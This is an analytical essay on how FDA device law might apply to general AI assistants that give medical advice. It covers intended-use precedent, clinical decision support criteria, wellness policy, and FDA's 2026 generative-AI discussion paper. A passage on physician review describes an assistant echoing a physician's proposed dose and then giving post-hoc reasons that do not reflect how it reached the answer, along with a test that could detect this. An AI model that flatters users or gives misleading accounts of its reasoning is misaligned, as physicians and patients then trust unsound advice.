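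Judge Greene (1989), in *United States v. 22 Rectangular or Cylindrical Devices*, rejected both arguments and held that the test was intended use. He wrote that a product's actual use can show intent, and that in actual use the sterilizer played "an integral role in the surgical treatment of patients." A physician had testified for the government that badly sterilized instruments can cause fatal infections. But Greene had already found a medical purpose in the company's materials. The labeling pictured a scalpel and an artificial hip, and the company claimed in a letter to dentists that the machine could prevent the transmission of AIDS.

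Nobody disputed how customers used the MD-200, but the evidence of that use helped answer whether cleaning a scalpel is close enough to treating a patient. A regulator could use evidence about assistants in the same way. If patients routinely inject the doses an assistant names, it is difficult to maintain that its answers are only general information. Greene also relied on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so FDA would now have to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

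The Toftness Radiation Detector was a chiropractic instrument that, as Judge Cudahy described it in 1984, purportedly picked up electromagnetic radiation from the body and focused it so that a chiropractor could find conditions needing treatment. According to FDA's summary, the court considered testimony that practitioners had used the detector to treat patients, along with the training program and financial arrangements the defendant offered. The trial judge permanently prohibited all use of the detector. According to the chiropractic publisher MPA Media, the defendant also had to give FDA a list of everyone who had received the training or probably owned a detector.

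When a seller teaches people to use a product in a particular way, it can hardly claim that it didn't intend that use. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant would be a company training clinic staff to enter patients' symptoms, or having the interface suggest "ask about your medication dose" to new users. Uses that people discover for themselves are much weaker evidence of what the company intended.

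A 1966 Nebraska case about a machine called the Cameron Spitler Amblyo-Syntonizer comes closest to relying on use without claims. The man contesting the seizure said nobody had represented the machines as a cure for any particular eye problem, but he admitted that they were used to treat some. The court held that each machine was clearly a device. His admission was stronger evidence than a survey of customers would have been, because it came from a party to the case.

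### When use is the only evidence

Two appeals courts considered how far FDA can go when sellers have made no medical claims at all, and both required a great deal.

In 1973 FDA restricted vitamin A above 10,000 international units per dose, and vitamin D above 400, to prescription sale on the basis that they were drugs. These products were sold as dietary supplements, and FDA's record contained no manufacturer claims that they treated disease. FDA called them drugs because other people widely promoted high doses as treatments, and because the doses had no recognized nutritional value and could be toxic.

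The Second Circuit had told FDA that evidence that people used the vitamins at those levels "almost exclusively for therapeutic purposes," coupled with the lack of a recognized nutritional use, would be sufficient to show intent. When the case came back, Judge Anderson (1977), in *National Nutritional Foods Association v. Mathews*, found no such evidence and struck the rules down. FDA had received more than 2,500 comments on its proposal. Many came from people who took the vitamins as treatments, but a large group took them to supplement their diet. People also believed in the therapeutic value of a wide range of doses, so FDA's cutoffs did not mark where medical use began.

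Anderson was also strict about the other evidence. None of the medical promotion in the record came from the vitamin companies, and the court did not treat promotion by outsiders as evidence of the sellers' intent. By that reasoning, a newspaper column recommending ChatGPT for diagnosis would not show what OpenAI intends, but OpenAI's publication of a user's stroke story might. FDA's commissioner had admitted that he gave possible harm to the public more weight than any other factor. The court answered that toxicity is not part of the definition of a drug and could matter only as evidence of a therapeutic purpose, which it did not show here. The same objection applies to arguing that an assistant is a device because its advice is dangerous.

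Three years later the issue was cigarettes. Action on Smoking and Health and thirteen other petitioners had asked FDA to regulate cigarettes containing nicotine as drugs. FDA refused because manufacturers were not making health claims. The petitioners argued that smokers used cigarettes to affect their bodies, a purpose that can make something a drug.

In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris*, Judge Tamm (1980) upheld the refusal. He accepted that consumers' intent could be relevant, but only if the evidence was strong enough to support an inference about the sellers' intent, which "requires a substantial showing." In a case like this one, he wrote, a regulator can make that inference only if people use the product for the relevant purpose "predominantly and in fact nearly exclusively." The petitioners had not shown that, and he thought they arguably could not.

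The Second Circuit described almost exclusive use, plus the absence of another recognized use, as *sufficient* proof. Tamm cited that court's decision but made nearly exclusive use *necessary*, which is harder for a regulator to meet. He applied this standard because the petitioners had offered no evidence of the sellers' intent apart from what smokers did. He was also deferring to an agency that didn't want to regulate. He did not say that FDA must prove nearly exclusive use when it also has the company's advertisements or design documents.

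Both sides cite a 1935 Senate report from the history of the 1938 statute. FDA quotes it in its preamble as saying that "the use to which the product is to be put" will determine its legal category. Tamm quoted the same page for the point that a manufacturer can determine that use "through his representations in connection with its sale." Together, the quotations mean that use decides the category and that the seller's claims can decide the use, which favors Tamm's approach. FDA has better support in a 1976 House report on the device amendments, which says that the government may consider a product's use in deciding whether it is a device.

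FDA changed its position on cigarettes in the 1990s. According to a text on FindLaw, the agency had gained substantial new evidence since Tamm's decision and now considered cigarettes a combination of a drug (nicotine) and device components that deliver it. One section of its 1996 determination is headed with the claim that actual consumer use may establish intended use. The Supreme Court's 2000 cigarette decision also left that claim undecided.

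### Two percent of what?

"Nearly exclusively" implies a fraction, and the result depends on what goes in the denominator. Suppose that an assistant handles a million chats a day. Call a chat clinical if the user wants a diagnosis or treatment decision for a real person. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| What the regulator counts | Chats per day | Clinical chats | Clinical share |
|---|---|---|---|
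| Everything the assistant does | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |
| Chats in its health section | 25,000 | 10,000 | 40% |
| Chats in which it names a dose for a particular patient | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The other 50 dosing chats might come from novelists, pharmacy students and researchers testing the system. The assistant and its users are the same in every row. Neither court set a percentage, but 2% plainly fails a test of near-exclusive use and 95% probably passes it.

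The company will prefer the first row. It can point out that the regulation uses the word "article" and that Tamm considered the cigarette as a whole. It can also object that the third row defines the use by its medical content, which ensures that the use will nearly always be medical. Almost everyone who removes a splinter with a sewing needle is doing something medical, but that does not make a sewing needle a medical device.

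A regulator therefore needs a reason for choosing the narrow unit other than the high percentage it produces. For software, the reason is that a single function has its own legal status, as shown by FDA's function-by-function approach, the statute's exclusions for certain software *functions*, and the agency's example of a locked function. This is good reason to ask whether dosing, taken separately, is a device function.

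The case law gives weaker support for using the dosing percentage to prove intent. The near-exclusive standard comes from cases about vitamins and cigarettes, and applying it to one function of a program means combining two lines of law that developed separately. Anderson's opinion is the best precedent for combining them. FDA accepted that lower doses of vitamins A and D were foods, and the court asked about use at the potency FDA had chosen to regulate, rather than what share of *all* vitamin A people took as medicine. So a court can look at part of a product category, provided the evidence is about that part.

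But a high-potency vitamin pill is a separate product that the manufacturer decided to make, while an assistant's dosing answers are not packaged separately from its other answers. The health section is a closer match because the company defined and named it. In the invented figures, though, only 40% of the chats there are clinical, which is not a near-exclusive share, because people also use the section to ask about insurance or exercise.

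FDA would do better not to rely on use alone. If it also has advertisements, user stories or training choices that suggest a medical purpose, usage data can support them, and no court in these cases required any particular percentage for that. The data would still have to be specific. Knowing that millions of people ask about health is not the same as knowing that the assistant sets insulin doses, and a company could honestly know the first without the second. (Measuring these uses from real conversations is a difficult problem in its own right.)

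How the company responds to learning of a use may also matter more than the percentage. Suppose its staff discover the 950 daily dosing chats. If they block personalized doses and check that the block works, it is hard to argue that the company has adopted dosing as a purpose. Intent is much easier to infer if they leave the function alone and start reporting how many users return to it each week.

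## Which decision support and wellness software escapes device rules

Some software intended for medical use is not legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five kinds of software function from the device definition. FDA staff listed them in slides for a March 2026 town hall: running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, moving or displaying medical data, and supporting clinical decisions.

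People often ask assistants about lab results, and the exclusion for medical data covers only some of the possible answers. Under the statute, as published on govinfo, it covers software for displaying lab results or giving general background on a test, but not software intended to interpret the results. Explaining what a potassium test measures would probably qualify, but telling someone what their own high potassium result means probably would not.

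The exclusion for clinical decision support (CDS) goes further by letting software recommend diagnoses and treatments without FDA review. Software outside the exclusion is a device only if its maker intends a medical purpose, which a regulator would have to show. A maker that does intend one needs an exclusion, or a decision by FDA not to enforce the device rules.

### The four criteria

To qualify as non-device CDS, a software function must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In brief, its maker must intend that it:

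1. does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from lab test devices, or patterns or signals from systems that take measurements (the *signals* criterion);
2. displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines (the *information* criterion);
3. supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition (the *recommendation* criterion);
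4. enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them (the *review* criterion).

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), an FDA guidance document, explains how the agency reads the statute. The consultancy Innolitics transcribed the document as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Guidance describes the agency's current thinking and creates no enforceable duties, so a court could read the statute differently.

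The signals criterion covers more than scanners and heart monitors. FDA counts an ordinary photo as a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose, so an assistant that assesses a rash from a phone photo would fail the criterion. "Pattern" means repeated measurements, though FDA concedes that there is a continuum. A single glucose result from a lab is medical information, while the stream from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. FDA also gives hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as an example of a pattern, but not a patient's average number of steps per day.

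Symptoms, test results and discharge summaries all meet the information criterion. In 2022, FDA limited patient information to the kind that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a legal commentary by Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), says this limit "raised eyebrows." FDA now also accepts other information if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance to care. Reference material should be independently verified and reliable. An assistant that answers from a named guideline would meet this standard more easily than a general model, which may have learned from both textbooks and forum posts.

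For the recommendation criterion, FDA counts nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers as professionals, along with physicians. Software that provides a ranked list of treatment options meets the criterion, but software that provides a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not, because FDA thinks it does more than support the professional's judgment.

To meet the review criterion, FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, and how it developed and validated the algorithm. FDA also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. In one of FDA's passing examples, the software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, names the practice guidelines behind them, and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria.

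### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued its current guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29 (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, March town hall transcript). The January 29 version, which is in force, differs only in a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions, so law firms' commentaries from early January are still usable.

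The larger changes are from the September 2022 guidance. Many involve *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise qualifies |
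| A risk score for a disease | Fails the recommendation criterion | No general statement; FDA does not intend to enforce for some scores |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation criterion | Fail the review criterion |
| Automation bias | A reason to require several options | A reason to require enough time and information for review |

FDA reasoned in 2022 that people are more likely to accept a single answer without thinking than an item from a list, and that urgency makes this worse (quoted in JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*). Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) objected that the ban on "specific" outputs added a major limitation to the statute. It argued that Congress could not have considered automation bias disqualifying, because all decision support involves automation.

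That argument is weaker now that FDA has placed its concern about automation bias under the review criterion. The word "specific" does not appear in the four criteria, but Congress did require that professionals be able to avoid relying primarily on the software, which more or less requires guarding against automation bias.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. The paper's age doesn't make it wrong, but FDA could have found evidence more relevant to how much physicians defer to a chatbot.

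The law firm Covington notes that FDA regulates the same software for urgent decisions as before and still has not defined "time critical." In its examples, FDA does not intend to enforce against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but it does intend to regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that nobody can tell from these examples where the cutoff lies.

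### When only one option is appropriate

The new policy on single recommendations fixes a problem in the 2022 guidance, which seemed to require developers to list several options even when good medical practice allowed only one. Developers would have had to pad the list with worse choices.

FDA kept its interpretation that a specific output fails the recommendation criterion, but added that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements "if only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Under FDA's wording, such software is still a device, although Cooley describes it as eligible to be non-device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA can later decide to enforce the requirements, which would be harder if the software fell outside the device definition.

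Covington notes that FDA also didn't say how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate. FDA's own examples apply this condition loosely. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospitalizations and previous antibiotics, although doctors can often choose among several reasonable antibiotics.

This makes the software's classification depend partly on whether its answer is medically correct, although what software does is usually a separate question from how well it does it. If an assistant gives a physician one diagnosis, FDA's policy covers the answer when every alternative is highly improbable, but not when two other diagnoses are plausible, even if the wording is identical. A regulator therefore can't classify the output just by reading it, and needs a clinician to work out what the options were.

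The policy fits dosing badly in particular. If an endocrinologist would accept 22, 23 or 24 units of insulin, then 23 is not the only appropriate option, and a tool that names it gives a specific output with no protection. The developer could have the tool list all three numbers instead, which looks more like a list of options but hardly changes the advice. (How strongly an answer steers its reader depends on more than the number of options in it.)

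### The insulin question under the criteria

When a person with diabetes asks an assistant how many units of insulin to take tonight, the answer fails the recommendation criterion because the person is not a health care professional. FDA gives a very similar example of software that helps a patient calculate a mealtime insulin dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and planned activity. FDA says this is a device function because it is not for a professional and it supports a time-critical decision. Better explanations or a longer list of options would not change the result, since the exclusion only covers support for professionals.

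FDA states that software functions providing recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device." Read literally, that would include a recipe app's suggestion to eat more fiber. The statement makes sense only for recommendations that the maker intends for a medical purpose, and it is disputed whether a general assistant's maker has that intent.

Covington was struck that FDA's 2026 guidance contains no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers for consumers. Early drafts had proposed enforcement discretion for some consumer tools, but FDA dropped the idea in 2022 and did not bring it back. The guidance also doesn't address AI directly, even though FDA announced it as an AI measure. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper to seek comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

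The physician who asks the same question about a patient gets further:

- *Signals.* If the readings come from one finger prick each morning, they probably pass. FDA has an example that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure from a wearable to predict hospitalization for heart failure, and it faults that software on other grounds only. A week's export from a continuous glucose monitor would fail.
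- *Information.* The current dose and the glucose readings are ordinary facts about a patient, so they pass.
- *Recommendation.* A single dose is a specific treatment output and fails, unless it is the only appropriate one and FDA's forbearance applies. An answer that offers several courses, such as a small increase or checking overnight glucose first, would pass.
- *Review.* This is unclear. If the dose is due in ten minutes, FDA may call the decision time-critical. If the physician is planning a change for the coming week, there is time to check.

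So a careful answer to a physician could meet every criterion except perhaps the review criterion, and whether the software escapes device rules then depends on what the assistant gives the physician to review.

### Can a physician review a model's reasons?

A general assistant will readily explain a dose, for example by writing that the morning readings averaged 190, that the patient had no low readings, and that guidelines suggest a small increase. A physician can check each of those statements, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the model arrived at the dose, because it generates the explanation as text, like the rest of its answer.

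Suppose the physician had mentioned planning to go up to 24 units, and the assistant recommended 24. If the physician's suggestion drove the answer, the glucose readings in the explanation are a justification added afterward. The physician would think the software had reached the same dose independently, when it had only repeated the physician's number.

Whether this explanation counts as the "basis" for the recommendation depends on what "basis" means. If it means the medical grounds for the advice, the physician can review it by checking whether the readings and the guideline support 24 units. Doctors assess a colleague's advice this way, without seeing the colleague's actual thought process.

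Or it could mean what actually led the software to its output. FDA's guidance tends to support this reading. It says that professionals benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one of its examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and told physicians so, but FDA still considers it a device, partly because physicians had no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations." An explanation that names the wrong variables does not give physicians that information either, and it could leave them worse off by giving them a false reason to trust the result.

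FDA accepts machine learning as a method and asks for a summary of the approach at a level suited to the user, not a complete account of the algorithm. Gonzalez and Newberger think the 2026 version expects less detail than the 2022 one. The most sensible reading is probably that a maker may leave out much of how its software works, but should tell the physician only what is true. On that reading, a rationale that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can support the medical grounds for a dose, but the maker can't present it as an account of the model's reasoning.

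Evaluators can test to some extent whether the assistant's stated reasons are the real ones. They could remove the physician's remark about 24 units and ask again, or keep the remark and change the glucose readings. If the dose changes with the remark but not with the readings, the assistant did not base it on the reasons it gave.

The review criterion raises two simpler problems for general assistants. First, FDA recommends describing the studies that validated the algorithm, so that physicians can judge whether it works for patients like theirs. A company that never meant to offer insulin dosing is unlikely to have such a study. Second, when recommendations rest on published research, the physician needs access to it, which is impossible if the assistant cites a paper that doesn't exist. In one FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails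 the criterion partly because it doesn't provide the full reports.

### Intent returns inside the exclusion

All four criteria depend on what the software is *intended* to do. The review criterion requires the maker to intend to enable review and not to intend that the professional rely primarily on the recommendation. A company could therefore write that its assistant is "for licensed professionals, who must verify every answer," and claim to meet both conditions.

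Here too, a product's label can conflict with its behavior, and the same kinds of evidence should help resolve the conflict. FDA recommends that the labeling identify the intended professional user, so the company's statement is some evidence of who the product is for. But if anyone can open an account, the circumstances of distribution are evidence against that statement. Checking users' licenses would be much better evidence that the product is meant for professionals than asking users to tick a box.

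A tool's design or advertising can also contradict its maker's promise that physicians can independently review its recommendations. The tool might show the dose in large type and put the evidence three clicks away, or its advertising might promise to save physicians the time they now spend checking. One physician's failure to open the evidence doesn't show that the maker intended physicians to skip it, but the promise would be hard to take seriously if testing showed that hardly any physician could find or use the evidence. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that they meet the review criterion, so behavioral evidence is already relevant to that criterion.

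Congress also let FDA bring a decision support function back into the device definition if the agency finds that using it would be reasonably likely to have "serious adverse health consequences." FDA must publish its evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider the severity and likelihood of harm if the software fails, who will use it and where, and whether a professional has a reasonable chance to review its advice. The same power covers the exclusions for patient records and medical data, but not the one for wellness software.

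### Wellness software and the WHOOP letter

The exclusion for decision support does not cover software for patients, so the maker of a consumer assistant may look to the wellness exemptions instead. The statute excludes healthy-lifestyle software unrelated to disease. FDA also has a policy of not examining low-risk wellness products, including hardware and products that connect lifestyle to a disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) gives an example of each. An app that encourages exercise for general fitness is outside the definition of a device, while one that says exercise may reduce the risk of high blood pressure may be a device, but under its policy FDA does not examine it.

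WHOOP, which sells fitness wristbands, tested the boundary between wellness software and medical devices with a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After the user calibrated it once with an ordinary cuff, the feature estimated their blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. The company said the feature was for understanding how the body responds to daily life, not for diagnosis.

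FDA disagreed in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of July 14. It told WHOOP that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so the feature was a device regardless of the company's wellness claims. FDA had long cleared blood pressure monitors whose labeling never mentioned hypertension. The agency also relied on more familiar evidence, noting that WHOOP's website had advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and that the feature displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge.

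In the enforcement discussed so far, FDA's letter to WHOOP is the closest match to a general assistant whose maker gives a sincere-looking disclaimer. FDA said that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh what the feature did by design. People were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which FDA took as proof that the disclaimers didn't work. FDA didn't say how many people did this, but it had other evidence of intent, so it did not have to meet the near-exclusive standard from the cigarette case.

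If FDA applied the same reasoning to assistants, it would cover many of their responses. Naming an insulin dose is at least as closely associated with treating diabetes as a blood pressure reading is with diagnosing hypertension. But Gonzalez and Newberger criticized the reasoning from the start. They thought FDA was "on thin ice" and had invented the idea of inherent association.

FDA held its position at first, announcing in September 2025 that blood pressure devices in general did not fall within its wellness policy, according to Troutman's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*. On January 6, 2026, it revised the policy and accepted that they could. It ended the WHOOP case on June 17 with a *Closeout Letter* (2026), saying that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified." FDA based this decision on changes to the product and its labeling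 as well as on the new policy, and it did not concede that the original feature had never been a device.

Under the revised policy, measuring something medical no longer automatically disqualifies a product. *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026) lists the conditions for products that use sensors outside the body to estimate measures such as blood pressure and glucose. The product must be low risk and not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It must not substitute for an authorized device, its clinical-looking numbers must be validated, and its claims, functions and outputs must not "prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management."

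FDA wrote these conditions for wearables, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the policy does not specifically address AI products. The conditions still give a fair idea of how FDA would classify an assistant's answers. A suggestion to walk after dinner might count as wellness, but a recommended dose for tonight could not, because it guides a specific clinical action.

The rules on notifications would be harder for an assistant to follow. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful, as long as it doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will want to know why they should see someone. A wristband can display its approved message and nothing more, but users can ask an assistant why, and it may well answer that the readings suggest hypertension. That answer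 would fall outside the policy even though the first message complied.

Disclaimers still have some value under the new policy. One of FDA's examples of an acceptable product is a wearable for elite athletes that tracks electrolytes, lactate and hemoglobin, with labeling that limits it to exercise and disclaims any use in diagnosis. It qualifies because the rest of the product, including its audience and advertising, is consistent with the disclaimer. A glucose monitor that uses a microneedle doesn't qualify, even though its labeling tells people with diabetes not to use it, because piercing the skin means it isn't low risk.

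### Mental health chatbots

The same boundary is harder to see in conversations about mood, which involve no needle or blood pressure reading. FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health on November 6, 2025. The FDA staff paper for that meeting used the usual test, intended use, to distinguish medical devices from wellness apps. Companies sell most mental health apps as consumer wellness products, which FDA has not reviewed.

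Low-risk devices under enforcement discretion fall between them, such as software that gives reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. FDA conceded that users may not know the difference between these groups. It had authorized fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, and none of them used AI.

Software can be a medical device without naming a condition. FDA has authorized software that measures attention and impulsivity to help clinicians assess ADHD, without identifying whether the patient has it. So if a maker offers an assistant for assessing patients, and it scores their answers to a depression questionnaire, leaving the word "depression" out of its output isn't enough to keep it outside the device rules.

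The boundary remained unclear after the committee meeting, where, according to the Congressional Research Service, questions came up about how to distinguish wellness products, devices under enforcement discretion, and the higher-risk devices that FDA focuses on. A chatbot can move through all three categories in one evening, from sleep tips to encouragement to stay sober to a course of therapy for panic attacks.

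### Products with several functions

Congress anticipated products that mix medical and other functions, though probably not ones that mix them as freely as general AI assistants do. Under the statute on govinfo, if a product has one function that is a device and another that is not, FDA may not regulate the non-device function as a device. But when FDA reviews the safety and effectiveness of the device function, it may assess how the other functions affect that function.

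If a general AI assistant's insulin dosing counted as a device function, that would not bring its letter writing or spreadsheet work under FDA regulation.

The second half of the rule could cause AI companies more trouble. A general assistant may use the same model for every function, so a change that makes the model more agreeable when editing letters could also make it more likely to accept a user's guess about an insulin dose. FDA couldn't regulate the letter editing, but when reviewing the dosing function it could assess how the change affected the dosing advice.

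## How directive an answer is

The FDA's digital health staff released the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026, seven months after the agency's guidance on decision support software. The paper's most useful idea for judging a general assistant is *directiveness*, meaning how strongly an output points a user toward a particular action.

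The paper has no legal force. FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and does not tell companies what evidence to submit. The agency also left open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many companies had expected draft guidance and may now wait months or years for a formal policy. For AI devices in general, FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and its key guidance came years later.

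The paper also doesn't settle when a generative AI function is a device. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the health-law firm Hall Render, explains that the paper is relevant only to functions that already meet the definition. FDA acknowledges that some or all of the ways people use generative AI in health care may fall outside its focus, but Covington points out that FDA doesn't say which ones.

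FDA has few precedents to draw on. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, cites a possible exception, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. But Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface over a fixed protocol, so whether it counts may depend on which part one looks at.

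### What the software does, and what happens if it is wrong

FDA proposes to grade risk on two axes. The first, the *activity axis*, describes what the software does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

1. *Non-directive information*, such as a score for someone's risk of a future cardiovascular event.
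2. *Action-directing information*, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. *Supervised action*, in which the software does something itself, such as prescribing a drug, while a health professional oversees it.
4. *Autonomous action*, in which no professional does.

The second axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. It does not account for how likely an error is, so an assistant that almost always gets insulin doses right would have the same rating as one that often gets them wrong.

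Innolitics reports where FDA's own examples fall:

| Example | What the software does | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Gives information | Low |
| Whether to go to an emergency department for chest pain | Gives information | High |
| How to adjust long-acting insulin | Gives information | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts autonomously | Lower than for stroke |
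| Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs in a stroke | Acts autonomously | Higher than for strep |

Software that acts is generally riskier than software that informs, but FDA does not treat all actions alike. A mistaken strep prescription usually results in a wasted course of antibiotics or perhaps an allergic reaction, whereas clot-dissolving drugs can kill a patient whose stroke came from bleeding.

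The chest pain and insulin examples matter most for general assistants, because in both the software only produces text. A company that says its assistant "just provides information" is placing it in the left half of the grid, but that position alone does not make the risk low.

A diagnosis is harder to classify as information or action. Crowell & Moring list assigning a clinical diagnosis as an action, alongside prescribing. FDA presumably has in mind software that enters a diagnosis in a patient's record. An assistant that tells someone at home "this is probably shingles" has only informed them, but there may be no record or clinician involved, in which case that statement is the person's only diagnosis.

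The grade also depends on who reads the answer. FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, since patients are less able to spot a wrong answer, and it raises a similar question about generalists who use a tool in a specialist's field. It may also place measurement and lab-test functions higher on the harm axis, even when they don't tell anyone what to do, because users often can't check a measurement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this resembles the review criterion for decision support software, though the two frameworks do not match exactly.

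### Directing someone without saying "should"

FDA suggests that non-directive and action-directing information may lie on a continuum. According to Hall Render, an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend," "should" and "consider." Similarly, a driver who hears "the bridge is out" will turn around as readily as one who hears "you should turn around."

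Take the person with diabetes who wants to know how much long-acting insulin to take tonight. Suppose that their current dose is 22 units and that they have typed in a week of high morning readings. Here are four invented answers, none of which contains the word "should":

1. "Long-acting insulin works over many hours, and clinicians usually judge the dose by morning readings over several days."
2. "When morning readings stay high for several days with no lows, many treatment plans raise the dose by 2 units."
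3. "Your morning readings averaged 190 this week with no lows, which suggests that your long-acting dose is too low."
4. "With readings like yours, the next step up from 22 units is 24 units tonight. Talk to your doctor about any changes."

The first answer would suit anyone who asked, and it gives this person nothing to act on tonight. The second adds a number and could still come from a leaflet, but someone who takes 22 units can act on it by adding 2.

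The third answer is personal, even though it gives no dose or dose change. The assistant has attributed this person's readings to one cause, when the real cause might have been late snacks or a missed injection. It doesn't mention an action, but only one comes readily to mind. The fourth answer gives the dose and the time, so the person has nothing left to work out.

Sensible graders could disagree about whether the third answer is more directive than the second, because one is more personal and the other more specific. They would probably agree, though, that an assistant that gives both answers in one reply has in effect given the fourth, because the reader can combine them. An evaluator who grades sentences one at a time would miss this.

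The fourth answer also ends with advice to talk to a doctor. Hall Render reports that, in FDA's view, such a line may not make an output less directive if the rest of it directs action, though Crowell & Moring describes FDA as still considering the question. The person can still inject 24 units now and phone the clinic in the morning. The advice would have more effect if it replaced the dose, as in "I can't give you a number, so call your clinic's night line," which still directs an action, but only a phone call.

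All four answers are text, so none falls in the half of the axis that covers taking actions. An assistant that changed the settings on a connected insulin pump would fall there, and would count as supervised if a clinician had to approve the change and as autonomous otherwise.

### How a conversation drifts

A conversation can pass through all four levels in ten minutes. A person might ask how long-acting insulin works, then why morning readings run high, and then paste in their own readings. The assistant explains that the dose looks low and that 2 units is a common increase. The person asks, "So 24 tonight?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, that fits."

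In context, that last reply confirms a treatment decision, even though it contains no drug, dose or instruction. The company could object that the user came up with the number, but the user based it on what the assistant had told them. A nurse who said "yes, that fits" over the phone would have trouble claiming to have given only general information.

FDA is therefore considering the risk of conversational products across realistic conversations, not just in single answers. Drift also weakens disclaimers. If the assistant wrote "I'm not a doctor" in its first reply and named a dose in its twentieth, the warning accompanied a textbook explanation and came nineteen replies before the advice that needed it.

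### Too little alarm and too much

Some medical answers are directive for good reason. When symptoms suggest a heart attack, a vague reply is dangerous. FDA calls advice to seek more urgent care *escalation*, and it counts both too little and too much as errors. Too little can delay needed care, while too much can lead to unnecessary treatment, crowded emergency departments, anxiety and, eventually, a loss of trust in the warnings.

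Suppose 1,000 people describe chest pain to an assistant and 50 of them need emergency care. An assistant that sends everyone to the hospital catches every emergency but sends 950 people unnecessarily, so its accuracy is only 5%. One that reassures everyone is 95% accurate but misses all 50 emergencies. Evaluators therefore have to report missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals separately.

OpenAI describes a woman in Indonesia whose daughter learned from ChatGPT that her mother might be having a stroke. Success stories like this one show a single correct escalation, but not how many people with tired eyes received the same warning.

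It also means a company cannot make an assistant safe by having it send every user to an emergency room. Under FDA's approach, that policy would be a product failure, even though it would look cautious to a lawyer.

### Ten things to test

FDA doubts that it can evaluate these products as it does older software, by testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, because the range of both may be too large (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). It suggests borrowing from the way physicians are assessed, which doesn't involve testing them on every case they might meet. A company would first run *benchmarking*, which is large-scale testing without patients, and then confirm the results under clinical conditions.

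Innolitics lists ten benchmarking elements in four groups:

- *Safety.* The product recognizes emergencies and escalates (S.1), stays within its scope (S.2), and admits uncertainty or defers to a clinician when it should (S.3).
- *Clinical proficiency.* It knows current guidelines and drug interactions (E.1), asks the right follow-up questions (E.2), handles numbers such as doses adjusted for weight or kidney function (E.3), and communicates in a way that people understand (E.4).
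- *Generalizability.* It gives consistent answers when a question is repeated or reworded (R.1), and works across demographic groups, dialects and literacy levels (R.2).
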